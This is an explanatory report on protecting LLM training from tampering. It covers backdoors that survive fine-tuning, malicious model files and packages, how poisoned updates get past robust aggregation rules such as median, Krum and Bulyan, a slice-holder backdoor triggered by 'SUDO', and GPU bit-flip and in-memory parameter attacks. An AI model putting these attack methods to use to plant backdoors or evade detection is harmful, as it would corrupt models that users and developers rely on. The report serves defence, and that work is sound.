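A backdoor survives the buyer's own training better when the attacker has prepared it carefully. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models a backdoor that sent a user's secret credentials to an attacker. It worked on all 100 test prompts at first. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion one and 7% for the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning afterwards made almost no difference. But when the attacker had prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement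 learning.

One of those backdoors would have been fairly easy to notice. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, and the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A buyer could have noticed the drop by testing the download and comparing the result with the maker's published score. A more careful attacker would presumably avoid such a large drop, and the comparison would have been useless for the smaller models in the study because their original scores were so low.

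A training run that starts from scratch may still use other people's models. For example, developers often download the classifier they use to select pages that are good enough to train on, and anyone who alters that classifier could skew the selection towards certain pages. The firm should check these models in the same way as a starting model.

### Files that run code when opened

Opening a downloaded model can also compromise the computer. Most training software is written in Python, which has a common format for saved objects called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's commands before anyone uses the model.

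*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the security company JFrog, which found malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites. The usual defence is safetensors, a format that stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions. Many sites also scan uploads for malware.

The firm's own checkpoints are also a risk, because PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has traditionally saved them as pickles. Someone who replaced a checkpoint on the provider's disks could not only change the model but also take over the modelling server when it loaded the file. This is another reason to verify the hash before opening a checkpoint.

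Neither safetensors nor a malware scanner can detect a learned backdoor, because the backdoor consists of ordinary parameters, which a safe format stores like any others. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such backdoors as a subtler problem than malware.

Some models also come with their own code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in that code, so the parameters can be clean. While the victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the code looks for secrets such as passwords and trains the model to output them later. Doing all the work on the firm's own computers would not prevent this.

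### Compromised packages

A training program depends on dozens or hundreds of packages that other people maintain, and installing a new version means running their latest code. In November 2026, attackers put a credential stealer into two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python package for building AI agents. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the stealer targeted login credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and for related services that build and publish software. The stealer ran whenever Python started, so a training script on the same machine could have triggered it without using the package.

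Although this was not a training library and the thieves wanted credentials rather than models, a stolen cloud credential may be all an attacker needs to replace a dataset or a checkpoint.

Signatures don't reliably stop this kind of attack. In June 2026, attackers hijacked the publishing credentials for a group of packages in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software, and released malicious versions of 32 of them. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, these versions carried valid signatures under SLSA, a system for recording how and where software was built. The record correctly showed that the packages had come through the official channel. Two days later, the attackers hid their code in a different part of the installation process, which most security tools didn't inspect.

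### An intake procedure

The firm can follow NCSC-NZ's advice on isolation by bringing everything in through one machine that has no access to the training cluster or its credentials. The work on that machine has six steps.

1. **Take a fixed snapshot.** Download each source once, or use a dated copy from an archive, and train only on that copy. For pages from an address list, look up when the domain's current registration began, and drop the page if that was after the list's date. This catches lapsed domains that someone has bought, but not a website that a hacker has altered or whose original owner has turned hostile.

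2. **Record and compare hashes.** Hash every file on arrival. If the supplier publishes a hash, get it by a separate route from the file. A match proves that the firm and the supplier have the same file, not that the file is harmless.

3. **Delay or randomize collection.** Wait before using newly edited pages and newly released packages, so that other people have time to find problems. If the firm crawls websites itself, it should visit them in an order that nobody can predict. A delay is useless against poison that nobody notices, and it also holds back urgent security fixes. The firm therefore needs a quick way to approve those.

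4. **Keep source records.** For each file, write down where it came from, when it arrived, who approved it and which programs have changed it since. Set a limit on how much any one website or partner may contribute. As the signed npm packages show, a complete record can belong to a malicious file. Its main value comes later, if a source turns out to be bad, because the firm can then find the affected batches and go back to a checkpoint from before the first of them.

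5. **Filter and sample.** Remove duplicates, text in unwanted languages, gibberish and pages that look machine-made, and have people read a random sample. A filter that catches 90% of the poison forces the attacker to plant ten times as much, which is useful but won't stop someone with a cheap way to produce it. Reading a sample is even weaker protection. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a person who reads 10,000 of them has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

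6. **Load without running code.** Accept models only as safetensors files, refuse any program code that comes with them, and convert older formats on the isolated machine. For packages, list the exact version and hash of each one, and install from the firm's own copies instead of the public collection. These measures protect the machine from files that attack on loading. They do nothing about a backdoor in the parameters, or about a package that was already malicious when the firm approved it.

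The firm should apply the same steps to partners' records. Because it knows who the partners are, it can also ask each of them to sign its upload and explain anything odd. It can train a small model with and without one partner's data and compare the two versions, but this will reveal a backdoor only if the tests happen to include the trigger.

None of this helps in a federated stage, where the firm receives no documents to filter.

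## Combining updates from nodes that may be hostile

In the federated stage suggested for the firm, 20 partners train the model on their own records and send back updates that nobody can read. The modelling server must combine these into one. Federated averaging does this by taking their mean, which lets a single dishonest partner choose the result.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose 19 sites report that some parameter should change by 1. The last site wants the average to be −1, so it sends −39:

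(19 × 1 − 39) / 20 = −1

In general, if n sites have equal weight and the other sites' values add up to S, an attacker who wants the average to be t sends

x = n × t − S

The attacker can do this separately for each of the 4 billion parameters. It doesn't know S, but it can estimate it by training honestly on its own records and assuming that the other sites got similar results. An estimate 10% too high would make the average −1.1 instead of −1.

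If the server weights sites by the number of records they report, the attacker can send a value that stands out less. A site that claims as many records as all the others combined gets half the weight and needs to send only −3.

Model replacement applies the same arithmetic to a whole model. The attacker takes the current model G, trains a version X that contains a backdoor, and sends G + n(X − G). Averaging divides the change by n, so if the honest sites change little that round, the new shared model is almost exactly X. The attack therefore works best late in training, when honest updates are small. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor attack on federated learning in 2018. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) reports that this attack also penalised the backdoored model for moving far from the original, which makes the false update harder to spot.

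### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Researchers call a node Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. Several rules for combining updates aim to give a sensible result even when some nodes are Byzantine.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the 20 values and averages the middle two. With 19 values of 1 and one of −39, the median is 1. It stays at 1 even if nine sites send −39, but falls to −19 if ten do.

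The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. Its setting, m, is the number of hostile sites it should withstand, chosen in advance. The server drops the m highest and m lowest values and averages the rest. With m = 1, it drops the −39 and one of the 1s, and the other 18 values average 1. Some versions instead keep the values closest to the median.

Krum compares whole updates. For each site, the server measures the squared distance to every other site's update and adds up the n − m − 2 smallest distances. It then adopts the update with the lowest total and discards the rest. Suppose five sites send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −39, and m is 1, so each total is the sum of two distances. The total for 1.0 is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the lowest, while the total for −39 is over 3,000.

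Krum can miss a single wrong parameter in a large model, because one parameter barely affects the distance between two updates. If two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of 4 billion parameters, the distance between them is about 63. Changing one parameter by 6, or 6,000 times the normal difference, raises that distance by less than half a percent. Bulyan addresses this by using Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates and then averaging, for each parameter, only the n − 4m values nearest the median.

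| Rule | Hostile share it should withstand | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | None | Every site is honest |
| Median | Just under half | Honest values for each parameter lie close together |
| Trimmed mean | Just under half, if m is set high enough | The same, and no more than m hostile sites |
| Krum | Just under half | Honest updates lie close together as a whole, and hostile ones lie far away |
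| Bulyan | Just under a quarter (4 of 20 sites) | Much the same as Krum and the trimmed mean |

These rules also take more resources to run than a mean. The server can compute a mean by keeping a running total of 8 GB, but these rules need access to all 20 updates, which take up 160 GB. Krum also compares 190 pairs of updates and discards 19 partners' work in every round.

### Small changes that pass the filters

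All of these rules rely on hostile values standing out. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg found that an attacker can do harm while keeping hostile values within the normal variation among honest workers' values.

The attacker trains honestly on the machines it controls. It uses their results to estimate the mean and standard deviation (the typical spread) of the honest values for each parameter. All its machines then report the mean plus a small multiple, z, of the standard deviation. Some honest workers' values will be further from the mean than that, so the false value looks ordinary.

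Baruch and colleagues give an example in which 24 of 50 workers are hostile. The attacker needs two honest workers on its side of the median to make a majority of 26. About 4% of normally distributed values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two. The hostile workers can therefore shift every parameter by up to 1.75 standard deviations and still control the median. The shift always goes in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many rounds as honest errors tend to.

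The attack also works against Krum. In a model with many parameters, even the best honest update is far from the mean in some of them. The false update is slightly off in all of them, so its total distance can be the smallest.

Baruch and colleagues tested the method with 51 workers on CIFAR-10, the small-picture dataset from the data-ordering tests. In the first test, a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In the second, 12 hostile workers planted a backdoor that made the model give a chosen label to any picture with a bright square in one corner. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%.

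| Rule | Fall in accuracy after the steady shift | Normal accuracy with the backdoor | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The drops in the second column are relative, so the 50% in the paper's summary means that accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. With Krum, accuracy fell to about 20%, on a task where guessing would give 10%.

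The plain mean did best because it diluted the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift a value by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. But a server that went back to averaging would be vulnerable to the −39 attack. Averaging also failed against a stronger version of the backdoor, which worked every time on a model that recognised handwritten digits.

These networks were small, with about a million parameters for CIFAR-10, and when a model gets only 60% right, honest workers' updates can differ widely. The attack did less damage on the easier digit task, where the workers' updates were more alike. It's unclear how much the updates from the firm's partners would differ, since the partners would start from a trained model but have different kinds of records.

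### What later defences added

The rules above use only the current round's updates, so they don't detect a node that pushes the model slightly in the same direction every round. Later defences make more use of earlier rounds. CenteredClip (2021), for example, limits how far each update can move the result from a reference point, such as the previous round's result.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much records of earlier steps can help in detecting hostile workers. It covers a related problem, in which different workers hold different layers of a language model and hostile workers falsify the numbers they pass on. When some workers kept sending old values, a check against the current average caught them all, but only 23% of the workers it flagged were hostile, and training failed. A check against a running average of earlier steps caught every hostile worker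 with no false alarms.

They also tested an attack based on *A Little Is Enough*, with a quarter of the workers hostile. The defence was built with the original attack in mind, seven years after it appeared. It caught all the hostile workers when they falsified activations. When they falsified the gradients that pass backwards, it caught between 75% and 79% of them, after 100 to 230 steps on average. The defence reduced the damage but did not prevent it, as the final loss was about 3.95, compared with 3.82 without an attack and about 4.2 with an attack and no defence.

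Another approach is to try each update on some data and see whether the model improves. Some projects that train models over the internet do this, as described below.

### Honest sites that look hostile

Robust rules work best when honest updates resemble one another. Dang and colleagues point out that when sites have very different data, honest updates may look like outliers, which also makes hostile ones harder to detect.

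Suppose two of the firm's partners are children's hospitals. Their records pull some parameter towards 1, while the other 18 partners' records pull it towards 0. The mean is 0.1, so the children's hospitals have a small influence. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean with m = 2. Krum would almost certainly pick an update from one of the other 18 partners. The two hospitals could therefore take part in every round but contribute nothing on the points where their records differ, and those differences may be why the firm wanted them. The average test score might hardly change, so the firm would need to test the model separately on each kind of record.

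Filters can also remove honest participants entirely. In one test by Dolatabadi and colleagues, on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the defence caught every worker that sent old values but flagged five honest workers for every three hostile ones. The researchers had not tuned it for that model.

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing are partial remedies, according to Dang and colleagues. In bucketing, the server shuffles the sites into small groups, averages the updates in each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than single updates do. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with an average of that update and the ones closest to it before applying the rule.

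Bucketing also gives each hostile site more influence, because one bad update spoils its whole group. If the firm's server puts 20 sites into ten pairs, five hostile sites can spoil five pairs, which is enough to corrupt the median. Without bucketing, corrupting the median would take ten hostile sites.

### Secure aggregation

The children's hospitals may also object to the server seeing their updates, since gradient inversion can recover records from them. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

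Suppose sites A, B and C have the values 1, 1 and −5. A and B share the secret 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 25.

- A sends 1 + 40 + 7 = 48.
- B sends 1 − 40 + 25 = −14.
- C sends −5 − 7 − 25 = −37.

The total, −3, is correct because each secret is added once and subtracted once. The server can't recover C's value of −5. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the leftover secrets when a site drops out.

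Basic secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need those updates, so the server has to go back to the mean.

Each site can keep its update hidden and still let the server check it by attaching a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is no larger than an agreed limit without revealing the update itself. This would stop the update of −39, but not the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues used, because those are no larger than honest updates.

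The server could also total the updates within small groups, without seeing any individual update, and compare the totals. But this has the same problem as bucketing, because with five groups of four sites, three hostile sites in different groups can control the median. Smaller groups also hide each member's update less well.

The full comparison can also run on encrypted data or inside an enclave. Encryption adds a lot of computing and traffic, which would be a serious obstacle with updates of 4 billion numbers. With an enclave, the partners have to trust the hardware instead of the server.

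The firm should agree with its partners on whether to use secure aggregation before choosing a rule for combining updates. If the hospitals insist on it, the firm can still require proofs of each update's size and test the combined model after each exchange, but it may not be able to tell which partner caused a problem.

### Training with strangers

The firm knows its partners by name and has contracts with them, but several projects have trained language models over the internet with participants they knew much less about.

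| Run | Parameters | Who could take part | What participants sent | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Approved participants | Updates | Approval in advance |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | Approved participants | Updates | Approval, and witnesses for results |
| Templar-1B (Templar) | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Updates | Tests of updates on data, equal update sizes |
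| Covenant-72B (Templar team) | 72 billion | Anyone with enough GPUs | Updates | Similar tests, update sizes scaled to the median |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Anyone | Answers to set problems | Proof of which model wrote each answer, and other checks |

Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* explains that machines can join or leave only between blocks of training steps. Some machines act as witnesses, which use Bloom filters to check the results they receive. Training pauses if there are too few witnesses. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items are in a set, so on its own it can show that a result arrived but not that the result is correct.

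Psyche also has a setting that limits what a hostile machine can send. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how machines can send only the sign of each value in a compressed update, not its size. Nous introduced this to reduce traffic, but it also prevents an attacker from sending a value that is large in magnitude, such as −39, though the attacker could still send the wrong signs.

The developers of Templar-1B let anyone join without approval and paid participants in cryptocurrency. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the main test, in which a machine called a validator tries out a participant's update:

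score = loss before the update − loss after a small step in its direction

A useful update lowers the loss and gets a positive score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it tests and keeps a long-term rating for each, like a chess rating. It assigns each participant its own data. An honest update should improve the model more on that data than on other text, while a copy of someone else's update should not. Participants also send two values from each block of parameters to confirm that everyone has the same model.

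In each of the 20,000 rounds, the software then scaled the updates from the 15 participants with the best scores to the same size and combined them equally. The validator could test only five participants per round, so without scaling, someone could have built up a good rating and then sent one enormous update before the next test.

The developers acknowledge that their tests may miss some malicious behaviour. This probably includes backdoors, because the score measures loss on ordinary text, which hardly ever contains the trigger. An update that improved the model and also planted a backdoor would probably score well. Control was also less distributed than the open admission suggests, because the validator with the most money at stake chose the 15 contributors and supplied the official checkpoints.

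Covenant-72B used a similar system, which accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 of those updates went into the model, so almost a third were unused. Failed checks don't account for all of the unused updates, because Lidin and colleagues wanted some spare participants in case others dropped out.

In an open run, one person can register many times, so a rule that works when just under half the participants are hostile offers little protection unless each registration costs something. Covenant-72B expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, a high-end NVIDIA GPU, so taking 11 of the 20 places would require 88 of them. Templar-1B paid participants in proportion to the square of their score, which made one strong entry more profitable than many weak ones. This payment rule discourages people from registering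 many times for profit, but it doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to lose money.

### Answers instead of updates

Prime Intellect avoided combining strangers' updates when it trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning. Volunteers' machines only wrote the model's answers to set problems, which a program scored, while a trusted cluster calculated all the updates (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so strangers' machines could still do most of the work.

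A model's answers are much easier to check than gradients. In Prime Intellect's system, each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens, which slowed it down by about 1%. A trusted validator could then run the finished answer through the model and compare the fingerprints, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. The validator also checked for signs that a smaller model had written the text or that an answer had ended too early. A formula assigned problems to each machine so that nobody could pick easy ones. If a file of answers failed a check, Prime Intellect rejected it and expelled the machine that sent it.

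Without checks like these, shared answers can be dangerous. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested attacks on groups of four models, one of them hostile, that trained on one another's answers. Blagoev and Ersoy work at Gensyn, which develops this kind of shared training. The attacks work because the program scores each answer as a whole. If a correct answer contains an irrelevant sentence, training reinforces that sentence along with the solution.

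Within about 40 rounds, nearly all the honest models' answers contained the attacker's phrase. In other tests, the attacks taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5, with a success rate of about 90%, and made them add a library of the attacker's choice to their programs more than half the time. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers report that the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion.

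Blagoev and colleagues then tested two defences, both of which stopped the phrase and the library. The first rejected any answer containing a token that the honest model would not have ranked among its 50 most likely. It did not stop the false sum, because 5 is a plausible token after "2 + 2 =". The second used a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer. With this defence, the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but the judge accepted only about 75% of good, honest solutions.

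Neither defence stopped an attacker who asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest correct answer. The model had generated every submitted token, but the honest models' answers more than doubled in length. INTELLECT-2's reward included a penalty for missing a target length, which should limit this attack, but the published checks don't appear to stop a participant from generating many answers and selecting those that suit it for some other trait.

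### A hostile holder of one slice

If a model is too large for any one participant's machines, the participants can use pipeline parallelism, where each holds a few layers. A participant holding middle layers receives only activations, not the text, but it directly controls the parameters of its layers.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker who controls only one slice of a model can plant a backdoor. They divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four slices and gave the attacker the second one. Before the shared training, the attacker trained its own copy of the model to answer harmful requests that ended with the word "SUDO", changing only the parameters in its slice. During the shared training, which used financial conversations, it added a tenth of the resulting change in those parameters to its slice every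 25 steps.

The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. Its loss on the financial task hardly changed, so the other participants would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, safety training removed the backdoor.

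The attacker has to know the starting model and which layers it will hold, but this isn't much of an obstacle. Every participant needs the starting model, and the attacker can prepare a separate change for each possible slice. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences. The median and Krum would not help, because no other participant has a version of the slice to compare.

The defence by Dolatabadi and colleagues requires several workers to hold copies of each slice of the model. Trusted machines between the slices compare the activations and gradients the workers send. The researchers assume that fewer than half the workers on any slice are hostile, that honest workers run the first and last layers, and that everyone is honest during a warm-up period. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, the defence caught 69% of the hostile workers and kept the loss within 0.05 of the loss in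 a run without an attack.

In a smaller model, however, it caught none of the workers that reversed gradients or flipped some of their signs, and the loss rose from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who stays below the detection threshold can do only limited harm to training. This guarantee offers little protection against a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted, which barely affects the loss.

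### Choosing a rule and noticing when it fails

The firm can choose its method for the federated stage in six steps.

1. Count the parties that could act together. The 64 rented GPUs count as one party because the same provider controls them all. Partners that share an IT supplier may also count as one. If anyone can join, there is no reliable number, and strangers should only do work that the firm can check.

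2. Limit weights and sizes. Use record counts agreed in the contracts instead of the ones sites report, and shrink any update that is larger than the median size. In the opening example, this turns −39 into −1, so the average becomes 0.9. It also keeps every honest site in the run.

3. Measure how much honest sites differ. Rehearse on the firm's own machines, using sample records that resemble each partner's. If the updates are similar, use a trimmed mean, with m equal to the number of hostile sites the firm wants to withstand. If they differ widely, an average of the size-limited updates is probably better, along with a test of each update on separate data. Krum is a poor choice in either case because it discards so much work.

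4. Set the threshold from the rehearsal. Dolatabadi and colleagues start by flagging anything that is further from the median than 1.5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. If the updates' distances from the average have quartiles of 8 and 12 and a median of 10, the firm would flag anything below 4 or above 16. It can then adjust the multiple until false alarms are rare enough to investigate. The 20 exchanges produce 400 updates, so a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about four calls to innocent partners.

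5. Attack the rehearsal. Have simulated sites send an enormous value, a small steady shift and a harmless backdoor with a known trigger. This shows how much damage each one does before the threshold catches it, if it ever does.

6. Watch each partner separately during the real run. Warning signs include a rising loss on one partner's kind of record, a site whose values the server trims in every round, and sites that send almost identical updates. The hostile workers in *A Little Is Enough* all sent the same update, although a careful attacker would vary them. If the partners agree, the firm should keep all 400 updates, which would take up 3.2 TB. When it confirms a problem, it can then go back to the checkpoint from before that partner's first suspicious update, leave the partner out and repeat the later exchanges.

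## Renting machines shared with other customers

A cloud provider makes money by having many customers share its buildings, networks and disks, and often its machines. The invented firm's 64 GPUs would normally come eight to a machine, so it can expect to have eight machines to itself. It would still share a network, a storage system and the provider's management software with unknown customers. One of them might get past the separation between customers and change the firm's model. That separation doesn't stop the cloud provider itself, so the firm needs a different kind of protection against the provider.

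### What separates one customer from another

Containers are the lightest form of separation. A container gives a program its own view of files and other programs, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. A bug in the kernel, or in the privileged software that starts containers, can let a program break out and take over the machine. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines, and an intruder who escapes from a container inside one of them still has to get past the hypervisor.

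| Layer | What it does | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container | Gives a program its own view of the machine | Outdated software lets the program reach the rest of the machine |
| Virtual machine | Gives a customer its own operating system | The hypervisor has a flaw |
| Network partition | Limits which machines can exchange messages | The provider leaves a partition open that includes everyone |
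| Storage permissions | Limit which accounts can open which files | The storage server doesn't enforce them |
| Network card | Applies the provider's traffic rules | A customer's machine can change the card's software |
| Wiping between customers | Removes whatever the last customer left | The provider reinstalls the disk but not the card |

A customer who rents whole machines avoids the first two risks but still depends on the other four layers. A training cluster normally has one network that connects to the internet and another, the backend, that carries gradients between GPUs. Many backends use InfiniBand, a fast network on which two machines can exchange messages only if they hold the same partition key. Training software doesn't usually encrypt gradients, so a stranger's machine inside the customer's partition would be well placed to attack.

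Many providers now use network cards that are small computers, with their own processor, memory and operating system. Providers run their traffic rules on the card so that a customer who controls the machine can't switch them off. But Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's BlueField cards by default treat the machine's administrator as trusted, and in a GPU cloud the administrator is often the customer. Reinstalling the software on the machine's disk doesn't change the software on the card. A previous customer could therefore leave altered software on a card that the firm's traffic later passes through.

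### What SemiAnalysis found

Nanos and colleagues ran their tests for the research company SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. They looked only for faults that were already public, some for more than three years.

Several of the faults exposed information about other customers. One provider gave each customer a dashboard of its own machines, but fetched the figures with an access token that could read every customer's data. The testers could see other customers' GPU usage, project names and disk usage. Those customers included banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. On one InfiniBand network, the provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default one active, and the testers could see the names of 532 machines and other endpoints. On another, the testers' four machines couldn't reach one another but could find 80 machines on the network.

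At several providers, the testers also escaped from a container through a vulnerability that NVIDIA had fixed in 2025, and gained administrator access to the virtual machine running it. They stopped there, so the virtual machine limited the damage, but they report breaking out of virtual machines elsewhere.

In the most serious case, a provider's customers shared the software that assigns containers to machines. Much of it was more than two years out of date, and the rules that should have blocked traffic between customers were not working properly. The testers controlled two customer accounts and ran code in one from the other. The system's real customers included a company that sells answers from open models to the public.

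SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these results, since it rates the same providers and sells research on them. It also told some providers' customers and investors about faults when the providers were slow to respond. The article names few of the providers at fault and seldom gives the number of the 25 that had a particular problem, so a customer can't use it to estimate the risk at any one company. At least one fault may have come from the test itself, because the provider said it had handed over the machines before it finished setting them up. However, the researchers say that every provider either confirmed a fix or had one the researchers could verify, which suggests that the faults were real.

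Most of the testers' findings were breaches of confidentiality, which leave the model unchanged unless the exposed files include a password that grants write access. But an intruder who can run code in another customer's account could edit the training program or replace a checkpoint. The testers showed that this was possible at one provider, but they didn't alter a model.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

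An attack called Rowhammer can let one customer change another's data without having permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from the rows beside it. This kind of memory refreshes its cells at least every 32 milliseconds, but if enough charge leaks away before the next refresh, a 1 can become a 0 or the reverse.

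Researchers had known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the A6000. The attack produced only eight bit flips across the four sections of memory tested, but a single well-placed flip was enough to reduce accuracy by between 56% and 80% in five image-recognition models. The attack's website gives an example in which accuracy dropped from 80% to 0.1%.

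The reason is the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit number of the kind these models used has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits:

value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + digits/1024)

A parameter of 0.02 has a stored exponent of 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the exponent to 11001, or 25, which makes the value 2¹⁶ times as large, about 1,311. The parameter then far outweighs everything the layer adds it to. Flipping the last of the ten fraction bits would change 0.02 by less than 0.1%, too little for anyone to notice.

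The Rowhammer attack works only if the attacker and the victim share one physical GPU, for example by taking turns on it, and error correction is off. A careful customer can avoid both conditions. NVIDIA responded by recommending that customers turn error correction on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction slows finished models running on an A6000 by up to 10%.

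Error correction is a weaker defence than this advice implied. The researchers believe that these cards store eight check bits for every 16 bytes, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the card may change the data to another wrong value. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, some flips land in the same 16 bytes. With error correction off, they counted 387 such groups of 16 bytes with two flips and two groups with three.

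The attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour with error correction on. The researchers also used it to take full control of the computer that held the card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this worked on all four types of card with error correction on. The paper describes testing error correction only on the A6000, because the researchers had rented the other cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn it on.

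Taking over the machine is a greater danger to the model's integrity than random bit flips. Three other recent attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also aimed to do this. GPUBreach, for example, changed the tables a GPU uses to locate each program's data. An intruder with this control can set any parameter to any value and is no longer limited to memory cells that happen to be weak.

The firm's run is less exposed than these results suggest. Both teams attacked GDDR6, the memory in workstation cards, while an H100 uses HBM, a stacked kind. HBM may be vulnerable too, since laboratory tests on an older generation, HBM2, produced bit flips after about 20,000 activations of a row. But other people can't hammer the memory of the firm's GPUs if they can't run programs on them.

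During training, unlike when a finished model is in use, the firm's server sends out fresh parameters after each step, so a flipped parameter on one worker would last for only one step. A value thousands of times too large would probably distort that worker's gradient so much that the server would detect it if it checked the gradient's size. A flip in the server's own copy would last longer. Researchers have also planted backdoors with carefully chosen flips, so a sudden loss of accuracy isn't the only possible result.

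### Changing a model after the hash check

A hash check shows that the file on the disk is the right one, but the computer then copies the file into memory and works on the copy. Anyone with enough control of the machine can change that copy. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report by the security company Eclypsium, which describes an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the model that is running.

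Eclypsium demonstrated such changes on an NVIDIA system in October 2026. It remotely altered a model's parameters so that the model gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan, and an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each attack took less than a minute, and two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026). NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

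Both companies have a commercial interest in the demonstration. Eclypsium sells products that monitor hardware and firmware, the software built into devices. Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA, so it wasn't an independent test of NVIDIA's equipment.

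The attack also requires the intruder to already control some privileged part of the computer, and Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the machine's own operating system and drivers as the easiest target. The demonstration therefore shows what an intruder can do after breaking in, but gives little evidence of how often someone could break in. It is most useful for showing that the change can be subtle. Geller quotes a warning in the report that a coding model could be biased towards choosing an unsafe software component, which few users would trace back to the hardware.

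The demonstration used finished models, but the same gap exists during training, where it may do more lasting harm. If someone edits the parameters in memory, the next training step starts from the edited values. The training program later saves them in a checkpoint. If it also computes a new hash, later checks against that hash will pass. Further training might undo part of the change, but nobody tested this.

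Because all 64 GPUs should hold identical copies of the model, the firm can check them by having each worker hash its copy every few hundred steps and send the result to the firm's server. At 1 GB per second, hashing the 8 GB of parameters takes eight seconds. If 63 hashes agree and one doesn't, the firm has found a faulty or altered copy. The check won't catch an intruder who changes all 64 copies or makes the workers report false hashes, and it doesn't protect the server's copy.

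### Open job queues and a hostile colleague

Attackers have often broken into training clusters without defeating any of the layers above, because the owners had left access unprotected. Ray is a popular program for spreading Python work over many machines. Its developers assumed that it would run inside a private network, so for years it accepted jobs without a password from anyone who could reach it. Some users connected it to the internet anyway.

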